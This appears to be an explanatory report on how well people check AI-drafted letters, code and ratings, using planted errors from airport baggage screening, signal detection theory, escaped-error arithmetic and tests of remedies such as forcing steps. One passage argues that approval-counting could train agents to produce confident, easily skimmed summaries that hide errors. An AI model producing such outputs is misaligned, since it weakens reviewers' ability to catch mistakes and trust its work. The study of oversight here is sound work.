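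Dwell time was a weak signal. Students who took longer failed somewhat fewer checks (correlation −0.26), but with 55 students this is just short of statistical significance. They also did slightly worse on the exercise (−0.17). Dwell time averaged 12.2 seconds, which is long for a single line of code, so students were probably thinking about their own program for much of it. Hutchison and colleagues note that an experienced programmer may reject a bad line at a glance while a novice puzzles over it. Time and pauses were more closely related to success in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where people had whole functions to read.

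Students who ran their code more often tended to pass more of the exercise's tests, but they also failed more attention checks. They may have accepted lines quickly and relied on running the program to find mistakes. That can be a reasonable way to check code, but Clover would still count accepting a faulty line as a failure even if the student corrected it later. Hutchison and colleagues conclude that no single metric reliably captures critical engagement. That seems right, given how differently these measures behaved.

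### Planted errors in baggage screening

Without planted errors, an organisation knows only about the mistakes its reviewers caught and the ones that later caused trouble, so it can't tell whether a fast reviewer is careless or just quick. Planting known errors solves this problem. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea back to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed it in connection with radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

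Airports now use planted errors routinely. In *threat image projection*, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button when they suspect a prohibited item. If the item was projected, the machine immediately indicates this, and the screener inspects the bag again without it. The machine records whether the screener detects each projected item. The EU requires extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

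*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined how informative these scores are. The study used four years of data from a European airport, with about 1.2 million projected items and 728 screeners. The machines had added an item to 2.9% of the images. The study also had the results of almost 1,200 attempts by people the airport paid to try to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners with better projection scores were more likely to catch the real items.

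This is good evidence that planted errors can measure real detection, but nobody has yet published anything comparable for people who review AI outputs. Even for baggage screening, the earlier evidence was mixed. Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found a correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another.

### How many planted errors are enough?

A small number of planted errors isn't enough to measure one reviewer's detection rate precisely. If a caseworker catches 12 of 20, the best estimate of their detection rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from 39% to 78%. A colleague who catches 16 of 20 has an interval from 58% to 92%. These intervals overlap so much that a manager would have little reason to rank one caseworker above the other.

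The number of planted errors needed for a margin of plus or minus m, at a detection rate of d, is approximately

n = 1.96² × d × (1 − d) / m²

With d at 0.60 and m at 0.05, n is about 370. If the tool plants errors in 2.9% of outputs, the rate the airport used, a reviewer has to check about 12,800 outputs to encounter 370 planted errors. At 50 outputs a day, this takes about a year.

This is easier for a team. If 37 reviewers each check 50 outputs a day and each see ten planted errors over about seven working days, the organisation has 370 results. The true margin will be somewhat wider than five points, because the formula treats every result as independent and one reviewer's results tend to be similar.

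Buser and colleagues instead asked how much of the variation in screeners' scores came from real differences between screeners and how much from luck, such as getting easy images. Test designers call the first share "reliability", which is unrelated to the reliability of an AI system. Reliability reached 0.7 with about 100 projected items per screener, if the items weren't too easy. That is enough to divide screeners roughly into stronger and weaker groups. When a score has consequences for the person, Buser and colleagues cite the usual advice of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

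A standard formula predicts how the real share grows as a test gets longer. If the share is r for the original test, it becomes

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

for a test k times as long. To go from 0.7 to 0.9, k has to be about 3.9, so each screener needs about 390 projected items. Screeners at this airport met hundreds a year. Few reviewers of AI outputs will meet that many, so an employer who disciplines someone for missing eight of 20 planted errors is acting largely on luck.

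The items also have to be hard enough, because if nearly all reviewers catch nearly all of them, the few misses are mostly accidents. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended pooling enough data, using a large, representative library of threats, and allowing for how difficult each image is.

### Separating ability from reluctance to object

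A reviewer's *false alarm rate* is the share of good outputs that they reject. Suppose the caseworker who catches 60% of the errors also rejects 5% of the good letters. Signal detection theory converts these two rates into a measure of sensitivity, *d-prime*, and a measure of the criterion, *c*.

The theory assumes that each letter makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. The levels of suspicion for good letters form a bell curve, and those for bad letters form the same curve shifted upwards. The reviewer rejects any letter that raises suspicion above a certain level. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, and c is how far the rejection level lies above the midpoint between those centres.

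To calculate them, we convert each rate into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. For 60% it is 0.25, and for 5% it is −1.64. Then, allowing for rounding,

d-prime = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate) = 0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.90

c = −½ × (z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)) = −½ × (0.25 − 1.64) = 0.70

The caseworker's d-prime of 1.90 means that they can tell good letters from bad ones fairly well. At zero, they would reject both equally often. Their c of 0.70 means that they lean towards approval and object only when their suspicion is quite strong. A c of zero would mean that they had no lean either way.

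If this caseworker had the same d-prime and a c of zero, they would catch 83% of the errors and reject 17% of the good letters. In a thousand letters with 20 errors, they would catch between four and five more errors and raise about 119 more needless objections. The change is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 26 times as harmful as a needless objection. Leaning towards approval can therefore be sensible when errors are rare.

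Another caseworker might also catch 60% of the errors but reject 25% of the good letters, which gives a d-prime of only 0.93. The detection rate alone would not distinguish the two caseworkers. The second would probably benefit from training or better access to the records, while the first may only need to hear that objecting is worthwhile.

To calculate d-prime, an organisation needs some outputs that it knows to be good. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out four possible outcomes, in which screeners detect a threat, miss a threat, clear a harmless bag or stop a harmless bag. The airport data in Buser and colleagues' study contained only detected and missed threats. Buser and colleagues explain that a machine can measure false alarms by also showing stored images of whole bags known to be harmless.

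### A study to test the log measures

An organisation could test whether its logs are related to missed errors by planting errors in its ordinary work. Suppose 30 caseworkers each check 50 AI-drafted letters a day for 40 working days, and the tool plants an error in 3% of the letters. Each caseworker sees 60 planted errors, and the team produces 1,800 results. If the errors come from a library of 120, about 15 people see each one. The tool stops every letter with a planted error after the caseworker has decided, so that none reaches a claimant.

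For each planted error, the researchers write down in advance what evidence would expose it, such as the contract for a wrong deadline or the payment record for a wrong amount. The log records whether the caseworker opened that evidence. If they didn't, better access or a reminder might help. If they did and still approved the letter, they probably missed what the evidence meant. A second person also checks a random sample of letters without planted errors, because some apparent false alarms will point to real mistakes by the AI.

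Time on the letter with the planted error is a poor predictor, because people who find an error spend longer dealing with it. To avoid this, the researchers can use the caseworker's behaviour on the ten letters before it. Finding an error can't change how long someone spent on earlier letters. They can then fit this model:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a − b + β(x − m)

P is the chance that the caseworker catches the error, a is the caseworker's skill and b is the error's difficulty. The log measure is x, for example the average minutes spent on each of the ten earlier letters, and m is that caseworker's usual value of x. β is how much the difference between x and m matters. If β is 0.7, a caseworker who has been spending a minute longer than usual per letter has about double the odds of catching the error, so a 60% chance becomes 75%.

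The model accounts for how hard each error is to catch, because errors can differ in this as much as the refund and timetable defects did in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Without this adjustment, a caseworker who happened to get mostly easy errors would look excellent at checking.

Comparing people with their own baseline avoids penalising fast readers. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people rated their checking as more thorough when they had spent longer or run the code more often than they usually did. But people who rated themselves higher overall did not generally spend longer or run more code than others. If someone has been careless from the first day, their log will show nothing unusual against a fixed personal baseline, but their low value of a, estimated from the planted errors, would reveal the problem.

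The researchers should fit the model on the first 20 days, test it on the last 20, and compare its predictions with those from a and b alone. If the log measures don't improve the predictions, the organisation has no good reason to keep collecting them for this purpose and can rely on the planted errors. If they do, the logs could give an early warning between planted errors, which each caseworker encounters only once or twice a day.

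Even a well-validated measure would not show that anyone was complacent unless the researchers also knew how much checking was worthwhile.

### What could go wrong

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners could learn to spot such flaws instead of weapons, which would raise their scores without improving security. A later study by the same researchers, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, used a simulated screening task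 to examine how the flaws affect detection.

For AI outputs, the best source of planted errors is probably the system's own past mistakes. Invented errors are likely to be too crude or to reflect what their author finds interesting. Past mistakes are biased too, because the organisation knows only about the ones somebody found. To check whether planted errors are realistic, the organisation can compare how often people catch them with how often they catch real errors, using a careful second review to find the real ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration planned a similar comparison for baggage screening, described in Monichetti and Snyder's *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (2000), with real threats and projected images in the same test.

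Reviewers will also learn to recognize the planted errors. Once a few caseworkers notice that the planted letters all have wrong deadlines, the whole office will check deadlines and little else. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study had about 1,000 fictional threat images for each type of X-ray machine and replaced at least 10% of them every year. The 120 errors in the proposed study would be enough for one study but not for years of routine use. The immediate feedback that airports give may motivate people, but it also shows them what the planted errors look like.

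Planting errors can change how reviewers behave. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and airports project fake threats onto X-ray images partly to make targets less rare. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors during a study may therefore catch a smaller share once the planting stops.

If managers reward a log measure, people will do whatever raises it, which may not be careful checking. They can meet a minimum reading time by leaving a letter open, raise an edit count by changing "but" to "however", and raise a source count by opening the contract without reading it. Persic-Beck, Goldhammer and Kroehne (2022), in *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked*, studied a test that blocked answers for the first two seconds, partly as what they call a "naive attempt" to stop rapid guessing. A block like this guarantees a delay, but a person can spend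 it waiting for the button. Planted errors are harder to game, because the obvious trick of rejecting more letters also raises the false alarm rate.

Finally, detailed logs are a form of staff surveillance. A record of every keystroke and pause can reveal who is ill, who types slowly because of a disability, and who spent ten minutes on a private message. Most of the measures in the proposed study don't require that much detail. The tool could record that a caseworker opened the payment record and approved the letter after 40 seconds, without storing what they typed in between.

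Like the airport's screeners, staff should at least know that some errors are planted. Hutchison and colleagues kept their attention checks secret, but they had approval from an ethics board and the session lasted only one lab class. If an employer secretly plants errors for years, reviewers will find out, and those who feel tricked may start treating every odd output as planted. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. Team results also give a useful estimate sooner, because a team reviews enough planted errors long before any one person does.

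## How many errors get through, and what changes the number

A better AI system can let more errors through if its reviewers check less carefully. Whether this happens depends on the error rate and the detection rate together:

escaped errors per 1,000 outputs = 1,000 × e × (1 − d)

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong and d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of its draft letters wrong and caseworkers catch 80% of the errors. In every 1,000 letters, 100 are wrong and 20 of those go out. The developers then halve the error rate to 5%, but the caseworkers relax and catch only 30% of the errors, so 35 wrong letters go out. If the developers then cut the error rate to 2% and the caseworkers still catch 30%, the number drops to 14.

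The old and new systems let the same number of errors through when

e₁ × (1 − d₁) = e₂ × (1 − d₂)

More errors get through only if the share that people miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. The caseworkers went from missing 20% of errors to missing 70%, a 3.5-fold increase, so the error rate has to fall by the same factor, to about 2.9%, for the number that get through to stay the same.

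Less careful review can do only limited harm, because reviewers can't miss more errors than the AI makes. Once the new error rate is below 2%, fewer than 20 wrong letters go out even if nobody reads any of them. A decline in checking is most dangerous where people currently catch most errors, and matters less where they already miss many. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed only 39% of the silent defects, so an agent that made 39% fewer of them would do as well with no review at all.

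Making errors rarer is unlikely, on its own, to push reviewers past the break-even point. In the luggage-style searches, the share of tools that people missed didn't quite double when tools became ten times rarer. More errors would probably get through only if reviewers stopped opening many of the outputs.

The rate per thousand also doesn't measure volume or severity. If a better system cuts escaped errors from 20 to 14 per thousand letters but leads an office to send three times as many letters, 42 errors get through in the time that 20 used to. Even with the same number of letters, the 14 errors do more harm than the 20 did if they are on average more than 1.43 times as harmful.

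### What the engine gauges predict

At the detection rates in the 1993 gauge experiment, a computer that steadily detects 87.5% of 1,000 malfunctions leaves 125 for the person, who catches 33% of them and misses about 84. A computer that alternates between 87.5% and 56.25% detects about 72% on average and leaves 281, but the person catches 82% of these and misses about 51. Parasuraman and colleagues likewise found that the person and computer together did better when the computer's reliability varied.

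This doesn't mean that a worse computer is safer. The 33% is the mean of both groups with constant reliability, and their detection rates did not differ significantly. If we apply it to a computer that steadily detects 56.25%, people miss about 293 malfunctions. At a steady 72%, they miss about 188. The drop from 188 to 51 comes from the variation, and among steady computers the more reliable one is much safer. (The 51 also assumes that people caught the same share of failures in good and bad periods, although most of the failures came in the bad ones.)

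An experiment by Skitka shows that an automated aid can make people overlook more of the events it misses and still reduce their errors overall. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick and responded to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events but missed six and gave wrong directives on another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it overlooked 0.18 of them. But the aided students responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of all 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others.

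The aided students underestimated how often the aid announced events, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. People can evidently know that a system makes mistakes, and even overestimate how many, yet still rely on it instead of watching for themselves.

### From gauges to text and code

Better AI would lead to more escaped errors in letters and code only if the detection rate fell steeply as the system improved. The evidence that it does is mixed. The level of reliability made no clear difference to detection in the 1993 experiment, but May, Molloy and Parasuraman found better detection when reliability was lower. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study put in less effort with a better system and made worse decisions. GitHub reviewers approved more of the agents' code over time, but nobody measured how many errors they missed. None of these studies followed the same reviewers while their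 AI system improved, which would be the most direct test.

The gauge experiments also involved competing tasks, but reviewers with only one task could still accept wrong outputs. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, notes that automation bias also occurs when people have a single task, perhaps because the output is hard to verify. It adds that the effect of time pressure is unsettled. Romeo and Conti similarly link the bias more closely to mental load than to multitasking.

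A third assumption is that anyone who looks will see the error. This was nearly true of the gauges but not of the programmers' silent defects, so reviewers' care might matter less for AI outputs than it did for gauges.

Reviewers also can't adjust to a system's reliability unless they find out when it has failed. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that programs can check software and its errors surface quickly, while legal work needs a qualified person to assess it. A developer learns something about a coding agent when its program crashes, but a lawyer may learn of a missing clause only in a dispute years later. Developers can face the same delay when a defect causes no visible failure.

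How often people defer to wrong advice may also depend on who they are. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task in which participants answered before getting advice. The rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets. Results from students and online workers may therefore overstate how often trained professionals defer to AI, although many of the teachers and radiologists did defer.

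Finally, a simple prediction assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to find as the old ones, but they may be harder, because developers can most easily fix the errors that reviewers report. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, 50 easy and 50 hard, and reviewers catch 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. They catch 60 and miss 40. If developers then eliminate exactly the 60 that reviewers caught, 5 easy and 35 hard errors remain. Reviewers who are just as careful as before will catch 15 of these 40, so their detection rate falls from 60% to 37.5%. A manager might mistake this drop for complacency, even though the number of escaped errors has fallen from 40 to 25.

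### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

If one reviewer misses 40% of errors, two might be expected to miss 40% of 40%, or 16%. This is correct only if the second reviewer is equally likely to catch the errors that the first one missed. With the same mix of easy and hard errors, two reviewers both miss 1% of the easy ones and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall. In general,

share that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate between errors

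In this example, that is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. A second reviewer adds less when the errors differ more in difficulty, because the errors the first reviewer missed are mostly ones anybody would miss.

The programmers' results suggest that the difference can be large. Of 100 defects, half like the refund error, which nine of 12 people fixed, and half like the timetable error, which one of 12 fixed, one reviewer would miss about 58. Two reviewers would both miss about 45 at these rates, compared with about 34 if their misses were independent. The figures are rough because they rest on only 12 people per defect.

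Two reviewers can also share a source of error. If both read the agent's summary instead of its code, a false statement in the summary may mislead both. The second reviewer may also take the first one's approval as evidence that the code is correct.

People sometimes put in less effort when someone else is responsible for the same task, which psychologists call social loafing. In the earlier research that Skitka reviews, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. If two reviewers would each catch 60% of errors alone, but each catches only 37% when they share the task, together they will catch about 60%, even if their misses are independent. The employer then pays for a second reviewer without catching more errors.

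Skitka tested whether adding a second person helps by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Each student or pair had six chances to overlook an unannounced event and six to follow a wrong directive. On average, they overlooked 1.85 events and followed 3.25 wrong directives, and having a partner made no significant difference to either number. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to do, and only the pilots could press the buttons. A second reviewer with no other duties and the authority to stop a letter might do better. To make the reviews more independent, an employer could hide the first decision from the second reviewer and have one reviewer check the letter against the contract and the other check it against the payment records.

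### Careless ratings as training data

An overlooked error in a letter usually affects one claimant, while a careless rating can affect every answer the trained model later gives. How much harm careless ratings do depends on how the raters choose.

Suppose raters compare two answers about a painkiller, one with the right dose and one with a wrong dose but better prose. Careful raters choose the right dose 90% of the time. If the other raters pick at random, the right dose still wins a majority, and collecting more ratings can compensate for the noise. If they always pick the better prose, the wrong dose wins once they are more than 44% of the raters, and collecting more ratings of the same kind will only reinforce the wrong preference in training.

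A common training method scores answers so that the gap between two scores is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer the first answer. In this example, the first answer gives the right dose and the second gives the wrong dose in better prose. If all the raters are careful, the first answer scores 2.2 higher. The gap falls to 1.3 if 30% of raters pick at random, and to 0.5 if that 30% pick the better prose instead. If half pick the better prose, the second answer scores 0.2 higher, and the model is trained to favor the wrong dose.

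The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If accepting a label takes one click and correcting it takes five, the resulting data will contain too many of the AI's mistakes.

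Mitchell and colleagues argue that approvals at work could have a similar effect. A tired reviewer may accept any fluent rationale, and a company that counts approvals as successes may then train its agents to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. The next agent's errors would be harder to catch, so e might stay the same while d falls. The argument is plausible, but none of the studies described here measured such a loop. A company could look for one by comparing ratings with independently checked answers, and by testing whether reviewers catch fewer planted errors in each new model's outputs.

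### Where a remedy could help most

A remedy for one step of checking helps little if people mostly fail at another. The programmers, for example, relied on the automatic checks alone in six tasks. If a reminder had made them check those tasks themselves, and they had done as well as in the other 65, they would by a rough estimate have fixed about three more silent defects, raising the detection rate from 39% to 43%.

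In 28 tasks, people's checks could not have exposed the defect. If they had found evidence of it in those tasks, and then fixed it as often as the others who had such evidence, they would have fixed about 21 more defects, raising the detection rate to 69%. This estimate is optimistic, because the defects people failed to test for may also have been harder to recognise. A reminder could help much more with the gauges, where looking was usually enough.

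### Getting people to check

Simply telling people to check has a poor record. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every directive from the aid, and some were told in training that they must verify each one. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Participants whose training explained how people over-rely on such aids, and how to avoid it, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by those with ordinary training. But they overlooked just as many events that the aid didn't announce.

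*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* suggests why ordering people to verify advice may fail. People follow wrong advice because they check incompletely, discount contrary evidence, or look at the evidence without taking it in. An order to verify mainly addresses the first of these. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They clearly don't eliminate it, but a short explanation that reduces one kind of error by a third is still worthwhile.

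Experiencing failures may work better than hearing about them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. In training, some people experienced the aid missing faults, while others only heard that it might fail. Those who had experienced misses checked the alarms more and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the others did, and followed wrong diagnoses just as often.

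A related 2008 experiment, also with 24 people, exposed some of them to rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training. Those people then checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. People therefore seem to become wary of the particular function they have seen fail. An office that trains caseworkers only on wrong deadlines shouldn't expect them to get better at finding wrong payments, so its training should include each common type of error and some less common ones. Both experiments were small and used simulated plants, so the size of the benefit for AI-written text is unknown.

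Accountability is a popular remedy with weak experimental support. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But they may simply have been more conscientious, in which case requiring other people to sign off on their work won't make them equally careful. Some pilots also remembered seeing indications that had not been there, so a reviewer's sincere account of what they checked may be wrong.

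Handing the work back to people at intervals could keep them familiar with it. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this with 24 people who did a task by hand for ten minutes, left it to the computer for ten, and then took it back, four times over. They did no worse after taking the task back than before. But the groups had only six people each, and the experiment didn't test whether taking the task back made people better at detecting later failures. It also doesn't show whether ten minutes of work is enough to maintain a skill such as bookkeeping. Doing some of the work by hand would also take reviewers more time. If a caseworker writes one letter in ten by hand and this takes 20 minutes instead of 4, the average time per letter rises from 4 minutes to 5.6.

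### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

*Cognitive forcing functions* are steps meant to make people think before accepting an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, but picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

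| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Suggestion after a forcing step | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The forcing steps helped, but people would still have done better on these meals without the AI. The three steps did not differ significantly, so giving an answer first had no clear advantage over waiting.

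Across all meals, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing step and 56% without one. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the meals, so these averages imply that when it was right, forcing steps lowered people's success from about 72% to 67%. That drop could be chance. If it is real, the forcing steps made people rely less on the AI, which helped when it was wrong and hurt when it was right. If the AI were right 90% of the time and these success rates held, people would pick the right ingredient about 63% of the time with a forcing step and 66% without one. In that case, a forcing step is worthwhile only if following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one.

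People also found the system more complex with a forcing step. Buçinca and colleagues report that the step helped more for people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. This was true of complete answers, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. For picking the right ingredient alone, people with low need for cognition improved almost as much (from 9% to 26%) as those with high need for cognition (from 8% to 29%).

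Forcing steps have worked less well in later tests. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with low need for cognition.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the idea on AI-assisted writing, which is closer to ordinary review. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted errors in three of them. Before the final review, some people answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. People with the assumption questions accepted the fewest faulty drafts and people with the what-if questions accepted the most, but neither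 group differed significantly from people with no questions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful.

Even the advantage of assumption questions over what-if questions is uncertain. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, assumption questions had the worst accuracy, with 55% lower odds of a correct judgement than no questions. The adjusted analysis also made tasks with planted errors look easier than those without, the opposite of the raw results. One possible explanation is that the researchers accidentally swapped correct and incorrect answers in that analysis. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence for adding either kind of question to an approval screen.

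### Making errors easier to find and correct

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations of an AI's answers often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. An explanation can make the AI seem more competent without making its answer easier to check.

*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. If the letting agency's draft promises the deposit within 30 days, an employee who reads a paragraph about the AI's reasoning still has to find the contract. If the review screen shows the relevant clause beside the sentence, they can compare the two numbers in seconds. But if the system selects the wrong clause, the employee may feel sure of a wrong answer, so the screen should also make it easy to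 open the whole contract.

Hiding part of the answer has had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, but complete solutions reduced that reliance further.

Correcting an error should also take little more effort than approving it. The annotation experiment suggests that people leave some mistakes in place because fixing them is tiresome. A company could let reviewers change a wrong date directly, instead of making them reject the whole letter, choose a reason from a menu and wait for a new draft. This would help only with errors that reviewers notice, so it would not have helped with the 34 silent defects that programmers missed before they had any evidence of them.

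### Fewer approvals, breaks and rotation

Asking for fewer approvals could leave people more time for each one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent act alone within set limits, having programs check whatever doesn't require judgement, and grouping related actions so a person can review them together. They give no effect sizes for these measures.

Reviewing fewer outputs more carefully can catch more errors, provided the selection contains enough of them. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 20 errors, and a reviewer who reads them all quickly catches 40%, or eight errors. In the same total time, the reviewer could spend five times as long on each of the 200 riskiest outputs and catch 80% of the errors in them. If those 200 contain 12 errors, the reviewer catches between nine and ten. If they contain only eight, the reviewer catches about six, fewer than by reading everything. At these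 catch rates, the selection has to contain more than half of the errors to be worthwhile.

Systems with similar accuracy can need quite different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its outputs and the other for 29.6%. The second system's errors were probably easier to predict, so people wasted fewer reviews on good outputs. A buyer who compares only accuracy would miss this difference in review workload.

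When actions are grouped for review, the agent may have done damage before anyone checks the batch. Grouping therefore suits edits to a draft, which a person can undo, better than payments or file deletions. For commands, an automatic check can replace many of the approvals, as in Anthropic's coding agent, but someone still has to test the check to find what it misses.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shifts for long-running work, but again give no effect sizes. In Mackworth's clock experiment, having a fresh person take over every half-hour would have cut missed signals over the two hours by about a third, assuming the miss rate stayed at its first half-hour level. The gain for reviewers would probably be smaller.

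Rotation also interrupts people's understanding of the work. If an agent gets a new supervisor every hour, and each one needs 15 minutes to catch up, like the quickest of Bainbridge's plant operators, a quarter of the supervisors' time is spent catching up. This is hardly a problem with a queue of unrelated letters, because a new caseworker can start on the next one immediately. But when an agent has been changing the same program for three days, a tired supervisor who remembers the earlier steps may catch more errors than a fresh one who doesn't.
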